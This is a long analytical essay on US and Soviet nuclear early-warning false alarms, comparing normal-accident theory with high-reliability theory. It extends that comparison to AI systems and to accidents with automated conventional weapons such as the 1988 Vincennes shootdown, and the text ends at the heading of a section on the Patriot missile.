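A new display let the staff see what they were sending, and monitors on the lines sounded an alarm whenever an active warning message went out. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper published by the National Security Archive, gives the new condition for alerting the bombers as medium or high confidence from NORAD, or direct sensor data.

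The Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility that duplicated the 427M, to keep test data off the live screens. The facility began operating in September 1980 and gave NORAD the separate computer it had failed to get before the November alarm.

These repairs dealt with errors inside NORAD's computers and links, but they could not stop a sensor from misreading a real object. GAO accepted that such errors would recur because no design could cover every exception. Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events "have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences.

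### The night call to Brzezinski

According to a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff, one of these alarms nearly led Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to wake the president. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests that this was the alarm of November 9, 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012.

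The other details in Gates's account fit June 3, 1980, better than the November 1979 alarm. The November alarm came in the morning, and officials said they did not notify top leaders, according to NTI's press summary *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, when displays showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. SAC's crews were starting their engines that night, which fits Gates's account that Brzezinski wanted to know whether SAC was launching its planes. Odom was also on the line and described the conference call as "eerie" in a note quoted in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection. The call of October 3, 1979, also came at night, but it concerned only one supposed missile.

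Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and probably confused the cause of the June events with that of the November alarm. No document from that night establishes the date, but June 3 is much more likely.

### Sorting the alarms by cause

Most of the alarms had more than one cause, so the table separates the main cause from contributing conditions. Equipment counts as new if it had been in service for less than about two years.

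| Alarm | Main cause | What else contributed | New equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Ambiguous sensor data | Design that did not allow for echoes from the Moon | Yes |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Ambiguous sensor data | Object falling out of orbit | No |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Unforeseen interaction of test software and live displays | No separate test computer; possibly human error | Yes |
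| Kuril launches, March 1980 | Ambiguous sensor data | Wide early estimate of the landing area | No |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Failure of a single part | Message format; no check on outgoing messages | Yes |
| Oko, 1983 | Ambiguous sensor data | Rare alignment of Sun, clouds and satellite | Yes |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Ambiguous sensor data | Launch notice that did not reach radar crews | No |

The June alarms are the hardest to classify. A chip did fail, but the failure looked like an attack only because the test messages resembled attack reports and nobody checked them before they went out. GAO blamed insufficient software checks. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan criticized officials for preferring to blame a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape, which let them avoid harder questions about how they had designed the system.

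Human entry was not the main cause of any of the seven major false alarms, though it may have played a part in the one in November 1979. The clearest example of human entry causing a false event is one of the lesser events of March 1980, which began with an operator's error.

### Do alarms cluster around new equipment?

Four of the seven alarms involved new equipment. The Thule radar entered service on the day of its false alarm, according to Commonplace Facts. NORAD brought the 427M on line in 1979 and had two major alarms from it by June 1980. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union put Oko into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready. The sunlight alarm followed within a year.

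The pattern could still be chance. If warning systems had equipment this new 20% of the time, and alarms fell at random, there would be about a 3% chance of at least four of the seven falling in those periods. If they had new equipment 40% of the time, the chance would be 29%. The higher share is plausible because both countries kept adding satellites, radars and computers. The two NORAD alarms also came from the same system, so they count for less than two independent cases. Threat assessment conferences were also as common in 1978, before the 427M entered service, as in 1979 or 1980.

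The details of each case are more persuasive than the count. NORAD was testing software on live computers in November 1979 because the 427M was in use but unfinished. GAO did not expect the system to reach its initial operating capability until November 1981. Oko's designers had not yet learned how sunlight reflected off high clouds at that angle. They later appear to have added a satellite with a different view of the same missile fields, and they changed the software to filter out such reflections. The chip fits the pattern less well, since a part can fail at any age, but the flaws in message design had gone unnoticed partly because the system was young.

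A cluster of early alarms is different from a lasting increase caused by complexity. Engineers call the first a break-in effect. Faults show up when a system enters service, people fix them and the rate falls. If complexity itself is the problem, the rate stays high because the parts keep interacting in new ways. A simple model contains both:

alarm rate after *t* years = *L* + *B*e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *L* is the lasting rate, *B* is the extra rate at the start and *τ* is the time it takes for the extra rate to fall by about 63%. The break-in period adds at most *B* × *τ* alarms in total, however long the system runs, while the lasting rate adds *L* alarms every year.

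In an invented example, system A has a lasting rate of 0.1 alarms a year, plus an extra rate that starts at 1 a year and fades with a *τ* of one year. System B has no break-in problem but a lasting rate of 0.2. In the first two years, A should have about 1.1 alarms and B only 0.4, so an observer who stopped then would choose B. Over 30 years, A is the better choice because it should have about 4 alarms and B should have 6.

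If A's owners install a new version every five years and each version brings the same early faults, A's average rate rises to about 0.3 a year, making A worse than B. A break-in effect can therefore become permanent if the equipment is always replaced before it matures.

The 427M shows signs of both effects. It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and its builders had to use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time warning. GAO expected the program to take 155 months, compared with about 64 for a typical upgrade. The system's size probably lengthened the period in which early faults could cause alarms. Some of the problem also seems to have lasted. Bowsher testified that false events were still occurring four years after the main repairs, and that the lack of separation between the system's functions made its software very difficult to change.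 He gave no yearly numbers, so his testimony doesn't show how far the rate had fallen.

### How near the near misses were

Hart and Goldwater had good evidence for denying that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. The sensors detected nothing, and within minutes every command post believed the data were false. Starting the bombers' engines was reversible, and sending the bombers to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. Officers never called a missile attack conference. In a memo that Time later quoted, Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

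Others in government were more worried. Bowsher said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Neither claimed that a nuclear launch had been close. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own, and a US defense official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

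Sagan argues that officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Hart and Goldwater's evidence does not address this possibility, because it concerns two days when the sensors showed no attack and there was no such crisis. It is strong evidence that those alarms were far from causing a war, but weaker evidence that the next false alarm would be too.

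In the Soviet case, luck may have helped a great deal in catching the false warning, even though an uncaught warning was unlikely to lead to a launch. People who credit luck note that Petrov was covering for a sick colleague and was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Chatham House thinks a colleague might have examined the data less critically. But Petrov could not launch anything, and there were several levels of command above his bunker. Chatham House describes the Soviet posture as launch under attack, not launch on warning, and Podvig says the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

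Views of the Norwegian rocket differ even more. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten. Yeltsin's statement is direct testimony, but he had reason to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power during the war in Chechnya. Even the former Russian diplomat who believed the alert had reached the briefcase wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews.

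Luck probably mattered most in the form that the errors took. In June 1980 officers noticed that the sensors were clear, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the fault was so crude. The simulated attack of November 1979 was realistic (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*), so officers depended much more on the sensors to expose it. Petrov's best reason for doubt was that five missiles were too few for a real attack. He would not have had that reason if the clouds had triggered false reports of several hundred launches from several bases.

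## Normal-accident theory and its test against nuclear weapons history

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, that some systems will keep having accidents however many faults people fix. He counted military early warning among them, so replacing a bad chip or redesigning a test message would not end its accidents. In the break-in model, his claim means that the lasting rate, *L*, can never fall to zero.

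### Perrow's argument

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not foresee or see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack or time between steps, so that one failure quickly brings on the next. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything in a system can fail: its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings.
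2. If the system is interactively complex, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that nobody planned for and that baffle the operators.
3. If it is also tightly coupled, the failures will sometimes spread before anyone can stop them.
4. More safety devices cannot solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact.
5. Better management cannot solve it either. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions by people at the top, who can see the whole system. Complexity calls for discretion by people near the fault, who can work out what is happening.

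A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident sooner or later. Perrow calls it a normal accident, or a system accident.

Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, traces it to four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made things worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

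Complexity in Perrow's sense depends on whether parts share components, sit close together, feed back into one another or give operators only indirect information, not on size. He classes universities as complex and assembly lines as simple, or "linear". Size still affects how many interactions a designer might have to consider. A system with 250 parts, one estimate for American NC3, has 31,125 possible pairs of parts, and a 251st part would add another 250. Most of those pairs will never affect each other, and Perrow accepts that most interactions are planned and visible even in complex systems.

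Perrow saw a parallel between Three Mile Island and the NORAD false alarms of June 1980. The plant's operators knew that the automatic system had signalled a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. NORAD's staff likewise could not see what their equipment was sending. Yet Perrow was fairly relaxed about early warning. He thought officers dealt with so many false indications that the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well". This reasoning relies on practice and learning, which his theory otherwise treats as insufficient.

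### Inevitable does not mean frequent

Perrow wrote that the term "normal accident" is "not a statement of frequency". He pointed out that it is normal for people to die, but each person dies only once. At a constant rate, however low, the chance of at least one accident approaches 100% if the system runs for long enough. Over 50 years, the chance is 39% at a rate of 1% a year and only 0.5% at 0.01% a year. An accident is "inevitable" in both systems, but a government would have good reason to accept only the safer one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the wait may be far longer than the life of the system.

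An accident is inevitable only if the accident rate does not fall too fast. If the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that an accident ever happens is only about 13%. Perrow accepts that people have made many risky systems, including air traffic control, simpler or more loosely coupled over time.

Normal-accident theory gives a reason to expect some accidents in complex, tightly coupled warning systems. It does not by itself show that accidents become more frequent as those systems grow more complex, which would require evidence from systems of differing complexity.

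### The case for high reliability

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick asked instead why some organizations run hazardous technology with so few accidents. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called these high-reliability organizations.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list four conditions that high-reliability research credits with making organizations reliable. Leaders give safety and performance equal priority, and everyone in the organization agrees on those goals. A shared culture lets local staff act on their own within a clear chain of command. The organization learns from accidents and near misses, and uses simulations and stories to learn about disasters it cannot risk having. It has backup equipment and people. On an aircraft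 carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane.

The second condition answers Perrow's dilemma about authority. The organization centralizes its goals and training but decentralizes its decisions, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can only abort, which is a simple decision in one direction. A warning officer has no such safe option, because passing on a false warning and rejecting a real one are both dangerous.

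It is also hard to say which organizations count as highly reliable. Roberts's test is whether an organization could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. On its record from 1977 through 1983, NORAD would nearly pass if each of its 17,796 routine display conferences counted as a chance to fail, but it would fall far short if only its six threat assessment conferences counted. Dulac and colleagues think almost any organization still in operation would pass, and they note that accidents are relatively common in carrier landings. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period.

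### Sagan's opposed predictions

Scott Sagan set the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces. He drew opposed predictions from them, including these:

| Issue | High-reliability theory | Normal-accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first and the organization follows | Safety competes with readiness and with the interests of each unit |
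| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Authority | Well-trained local staff respond flexibly within common rules | Complexity and tight coupling make conflicting demands |
| Learning | Organizations learn from their errors | Blame and secrecy distort reports, so errors recur |

American nuclear forces seemed a favorable case for high-reliability theory because they had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident. If Sagan found Perrow's mechanisms there, he could expect to find them in less careful organizations too.

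### False missiles in the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the main American warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union, and did not cover Cuba. The Air Force hurriedly adapted radars in New Jersey, Texas and Georgia to fill the gap. This improvised network produced the two false warnings of October 28, according to Alan Phillips's list of mishaps on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation website. Where accounts differ, Phillips follows Sagan.

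Shortly before 9 a.m., operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that could have contradicted them were not working. NORAD learned that the warning was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

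The other warning came from Laredo, Texas, where the radar had just begun operating. Its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more, and the Moorestown operators did not correct the mistake. Again, no impact followed, and NORAD's commander put little trust in the warning.

Three days earlier, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, had mistaken a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

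These episodes fit Perrow's account of complexity well. The extra radars, the test tape and the sabotage alarm were meant to improve security or readiness, but each helped cause an error that its designers had probably not imagined. The evidence for tight coupling is weaker, because NORAD could wait to see whether Tampa exploded, and a man in a car had time to stop the interceptors. The same false warnings would be more dangerous if a government felt it had to fire before the missiles landed.

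### The bomber at Thule

The Thule radar was so important that if it went silent, NORAD needed to know whether a cable had failed or the Soviets had attacked. The two could look the same from Colorado. On November 24, 1961, SAC lost its lines to NORAD and the warning radars at the same time, and bomber crews prepared for war. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule contacted the base and reported that it was intact.

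By 1968 NORAD had three ways to check on Thule: the direct link, a B-52 that circled nearby, and a bomb alarm. The alarm's sensors were designed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. A display at the command post showed green if all was well, yellow if a sensor had lost contact, and red if it had detected an explosion. But during the blackout in the northeastern United States in November 1965, two alarms of this kind showed red instead of yellow because of circuit errors.

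On January 21, 1968, the crew of the B-52 near Thule were cold, and the spare pilot drew extra hot air from an engine into the cabin. Foam cushions near a heating vent caught fire. Six of the seven men bailed out and survived. The plane flew on over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

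Sagan asked what NORAD would have seen if the plane had hit the radar site or if one of the bombs had exploded with a nuclear yield. The radar link and the B-52 would have gone silent, and a nuclear explosion would also have turned the bomb alarm red. NORAD would have expected the same signals from an attack. The route map the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, according to Phillips, so officials in Washington might not have thought of an accident.

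This would have been a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards meant to be independent. It was plausible. Phillips writes that designers could not then guarantee against a nuclear explosion if a bomb's conventional explosives went off by accident. But much more would have had to go wrong to start a war. The radar in Alaska would probably have shown no mass missile attack, and the president would still have had to order retaliation.

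The aftermath gives some support to both schools. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash, which suggests it learned from the accident. But the flights had continued after a B-52 collided with its tanker over Spain two years earlier, also scattering plutonium.

### When a safeguard adds risk

The B-52 near Thule helped rule out an attack in 1961, but it could have produced a false sign of one in 1968. Sagan's *When Redundancy Backfires* (1996) later generalized this problem of safeguards that can themselves cause failures. Engineers had noticed it before him. Perrow quotes the nuclear engineer E. W. Hagen, who thought that extra components were both the main defense against failure in reactors and the main source of it. Perrow also describes a Ranger moon probe that lost power because of a short circuit in a safety device.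 In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

A simple model shows when a backup stops helping. A system has *n* independent safeguards, each of which fails when needed with probability *q* and causes an accident itself with probability *c*. If both probabilities are small,

risk ≈ *q*ⁿ + *n* × *c*

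With invented values of 10% for *q* and 0.1% for *c*, the risk is 10.1% with one safeguard, 1.2% with two and 0.40% with three. A fourth raises it slightly, to 0.41%. In this model, the second and third safeguards greatly reduce the risk, so examples of harmful safeguards do not show that safeguards do more harm than good overall.

The independence of backups usually matters more than their number. If a single cause defeats all the safeguards 1% of the time, no number of them can bring the risk below 1%. Dulac and colleagues mention a three-engine airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the same seals off all three.

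### What Sagan concluded

Sagan judged that the history of American nuclear forces supported Perrow's theory much better than that of the high-reliability researchers. He also put more weight on two causes of accidents Perrow had left undeveloped. First, people in a risky organization can attend to only a few things at once, so chance partly determines which solutions are applied to which problems. Second, groups within the organization protect their own interests, which can make training ineffective and lead people to draw the wrong lessons from accidents. Perrow welcomed both additions as further reasons why accidents are inevitable.

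La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the researchers had described how certain organizations worked and had not offered a theory that such organizations would avoid accidents. In a passage that Williams and Yampolskiy quote, he also praised normal-accident analysis as a way to counter naive decision-makers. His defense is fair, but if the four conditions only describe some safe organizations, they cannot show that a nuclear force with the same features will be safe.

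Sagan looked for near misses and explained how each one happened, so his cases show that Perrow's mechanisms exist in nuclear forces but not how often they operate. None of the cases led to an unintended launch. Perrow explains a similar gap between near misses and disasters in the chemical industry. After the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby was different each time. An accidental nuclear war may also require many conditions to coincide, and the fact that none has happened doesn't show which conditions were absent by design and which by luck.

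Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organizations change over time. Staff gradually depart from written procedures to make daily work easier, and the parts of the organization come to depend less on one another. When an emergency then requires close coordination, people discover that their habits are no longer compatible. The confusion between Moorestown and Laredo fits this last step. It also had a simpler cause. The network was new and had no settled procedures to drift from.

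### Can anyone refute the theory?

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its concepts poorly. Perrow's own classifications support the first criticism. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents, because he blames them all on large, avoidable mistakes. In *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review, he also excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster and reserves the term for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe".

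The theory's narrow scope makes it easy to protect from counterevidence, though narrow scope is not a fault in itself. If a complex system has a serious accident, a defender can count it as support or blame bad management. If the system has no accident, the defender can say that it hasn't run long enough or was less tightly coupled than it looked. When many computers failed to handle the new date in 2000 but the failures did not spread, Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

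Air traffic control raises the same difficulty. The high-reliability researchers treated it as a complex, tightly coupled system with an excellent record, which would count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept planes well apart, which would count in Perrow's favor. Anyone could at least check those design features without knowing the accident record.

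In a fair test, researchers would score many systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents. They would then count the accidents that came from interacting failures and divide by exposure. If the complex, tightly coupled systems had no higher a rate than the others, that would be evidence against the claim that these properties make accidents more frequent. But no finite record can refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually.

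### Attempts to measure complexity

Frederick Wolf noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book came out. His own work on refineries is the best-known exception. He represented each refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them and the points where operators monitor or control the flow. From these he calculated an index of the number of states that the plant could be in. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports Wolf's finding that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

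This is evidence that more complex plants have more frequent accidents, and Wolf measured complexity without reference to the accidents. But the index grows with the number of units and pipes. A plant with twice as many pipes will have about twice as many leaks even if no two failures interact, so the comparison needs to allow for size. Many releases also probably came from single broken parts, which Perrow explicitly distinguishes from system accidents.

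Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. He suggested that managers can create tight coupling through their budgets. If so, coupling is partly a choice that managers can reverse, and normal accidents are harder to distinguish from those caused by bad management.

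Sammarco tested an earlier step in the argument, that complexity confuses operators. He had 32 volunteers use a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated office lighting system and rate how predictable it was from 1 to 5. Across three sets of tasks, the median rating was between 4.4 and 5.0 for the simpler version and between 2.4 and 2.6 for the complex one. He also calculated 15 measures of complexity from a diagram of the system's requirements, and five of them correlated with the volunteers' ratings. Designers could therefore estimate some kinds of complexity before building a system. But the experiment did not record accidents, and Sammarco cautions that the measures may not work for other systems.

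Nobody seems to have studied warning systems the way Wolf studied refineries. Only a few such systems exist, militaries keep their designs secret, and the public record of false warnings is too sparse to support a comparison.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that both schools misunderstand engineering. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which she wrote with Dulac and Marais, accepts that complexity and tight coupling increase risk but rejects Perrow's pessimism because he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate parts that do not need to interact, or use interlocks that block a dangerous action. None of these has to add complexity. For example, NORAD's change to its test messages after June 1980 removed a hazard by making the system simpler.

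Perrow could answer that he too recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. The disagreement is over how far redesign can go before the system stops doing its job. A government could make nuclear command much less tightly coupled by giving up the option to launch on warning, but a government that keeps the option must accept most of the time pressure.

Dulac and colleagues disagree with the high-reliability researchers, arguing that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are fairly simple, loosely coupled systems whose staff understand the technology almost completely. The high-reliability researchers also observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather. Lessons from these settings may not apply in a nuclear crisis, when commanders cannot simply stop operations.

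The engineers' deepest disagreement with both schools is over whether an accident requires a part to fail. A system can have an accident even if every part does what its designers intended. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded, and its software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Extra copies of the legs or the software would not have helped. The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 was similar, since the radar correctly tracked a real rocket.

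Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, applies the idea to the American and Soviet command systems together, describing them as a single "system of systems" that could have failed even if everything in both had worked. One side's precautionary alert could look to the other like preparation for an attack. A safety review that covers only one country's equipment would miss this risk.

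### From reactors to AI

Later writers applied Perrow's two properties to autonomous weapons and AI, mostly by deduction. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that human operators provide slack because they can notice odd behavior and stop it. Removing the operator tightens the coupling, and a flaw in shared software could make a whole fleet fail at once. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that many uses of AI meet Perrow's conditions. Williams and Yampolskiy reason that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. They add that autonomous weapons are dangerous mainly because they raise the harm an accident can do, rather than because they fail in new ways.

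These arguments are plausible, but like Perrow's theory, they give reasons to expect accidents without estimating how many. The theory alone cannot support a claim about frequency such as "more normal accidents." Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, departs from both schools and traces military accidents to the way contractors develop the software.

Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight, so most appear to have been accidents. But the database does not indicate how many AI systems were in use or how complex they were, so it cannot show whether complexity made failures more common.

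Their most useful evidence is an older engineering problem called "bursting". An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its internal estimates of the machine it controls. During a long quiet period, its inputs vary too little to keep the estimates accurate, and they drift until the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies varied inputs, so the estimates improve and the machine settles down. Simpler controllers with fixed settings do not have this problem. A warning model that kept learning through decades without an attack might drift in a comparable way, though its operators could prevent that by freezing the model and testing each update.

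The paradox of redundancy may also apply to tools that explain what an AI system is doing. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two conflicting pressure gauges confused the operators at Three Mile Island, and they warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment they describe, however, a program explained a simulated household robot's failures with about 90% accuracy and helped inexperienced users correct them, though a wrong explanation did little harm in that setting.

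Reasoning from the theory can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* places AI beside nuclear plants on Perrow's chart but suggests that AI could make organizations less tightly coupled by giving people alternative sources of advice. In nuclear warning, a model that sorted sensor data faster might loosen the coupling by giving officers more time to look for errors. If commanders used the saved minutes to demand faster decisions, the coupling would be as tight as before, and the system would have one more component that people could misunderstand.

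## Accidents with automated conventional weapons

No false warning has led to a nuclear launch, so the nuclear record has no example of how people come to approve one because of a wrong classification. Air defense crews have fired on misidentified aircraft several times, shooting down an airliner and some of their own side's aircraft. Investigators have often been able to reconstruct what the computers showed and what the crews believed.

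Air defense resembles nuclear warning. A radar detects an object, software tracks and classifies it, and an officer has very little time to decide whether to fire. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes that in 1988 an American cruiser's crew decided to fire at an Iranian airliner four minutes after first seeing it on radar. A Patriot missile crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had about one minute. Crews can also make the opposite error and let a real attack through.

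The causes of air defense accidents may carry over to nuclear warning, but their frequency probably doesn't. Air defense crews in wartime face real attacks, sometimes daily, while every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. A ship's captain can also fire a defensive missile on their own authority, whereas an American nuclear launch requires a presidential order.

### Faults that begin with the contract

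Ding thinks most writers on military accidents begin their analysis too late. They examine how a crew used its software, although contractors and procurement officials made the decisive choices years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Users have little say until the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents because developers build displays that are hard to read in combat, fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and discover faults in testing when the design is too expensive to change. In an iterative process, users try early versions and developers revise them.

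He calls this software development lifecycle theory, and sets its predictions against those of the two older schools:

| | Software-lifecycle theory | High-reliability theory | Normal-accident theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Contractors and procurement officials | Military units that operate the system | Military units that operate the system |
| Timing of the key decisions | First contract and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | Operations and training after delivery | System design together with later operations |
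| How software contributes | Developers lack feedback from users | Crews lack the training to manage it | It adds complexity and tightens coupling |
| Trigger | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that escalates because the crew fails to contain it | A novel interaction between parts |

The last row is the easiest to check, because documents may show whether anyone knew of the fault before the accident.

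Ding chose three accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, so that he could test his own theory on the same cases. He added a successful operation whose software developers had worked iteratively. He drew on official investigations, declassified documents, archived discussions among computer-safety specialists and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems.

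### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats. It carried Aegis, a system that automatically tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to targets. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis had the correct altitude data, but the crew reported that the plane was descending toward the ship when it was climbing. Senior officials at first repeated the error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the plane had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it had been climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran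 Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

One explanation for the crew's mistake is the Aegis display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator of altitude change in the mid-1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. Operators may also have mistaken a falling distance for a falling altitude. The plane was approaching at 360 knots, so its distance dropped by a nautical mile every ten seconds, and a sequence such as 12, 11, 10 could be misread as altitudes in thousands of feet.

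Another explanation involves the plane's track number. The Vincennes had labeled the plane 4474, while a nearby ship, the USS Sides, had labeled it 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says this was true "but for the wrong aircraft". This reconstruction comes from the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, and Ding is more cautious about it. If it is right, the accident came partly from an interaction the crew could not see, as Perrow's theory would predict. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of reusing a number so quickly, and that Aegis should at least have alerted the operators.

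The official inquiry put more weight on stress and on "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of a trained crew to see the attack it expects. Later researchers thought information overload and awkward displays were more likely causes. Experience probably mattered too, since the officer directing the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

With simpler equipment, the captain of the Sides correctly judged from his own radar that day that the plane was an airliner, but he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture. That counts against trusting the more automated ship, but it isn't a clear case for removing automation. The altitude indicator Jaffe wanted would have automated one more calculation, and it might well have prevented the Vincennes crew's error.

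Ding's best evidence that people knew of problems in advance is a critical review of Aegis testing that GAO published three weeks after the shootdown. The interviews for it ended in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. Crews in the tests could work out roughly when threats would come, from which direction and of what type. The auditors found that the testing was weak, but they did not identify the particular confusion that led to the passengers' deaths.

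### The Patriot in two wars

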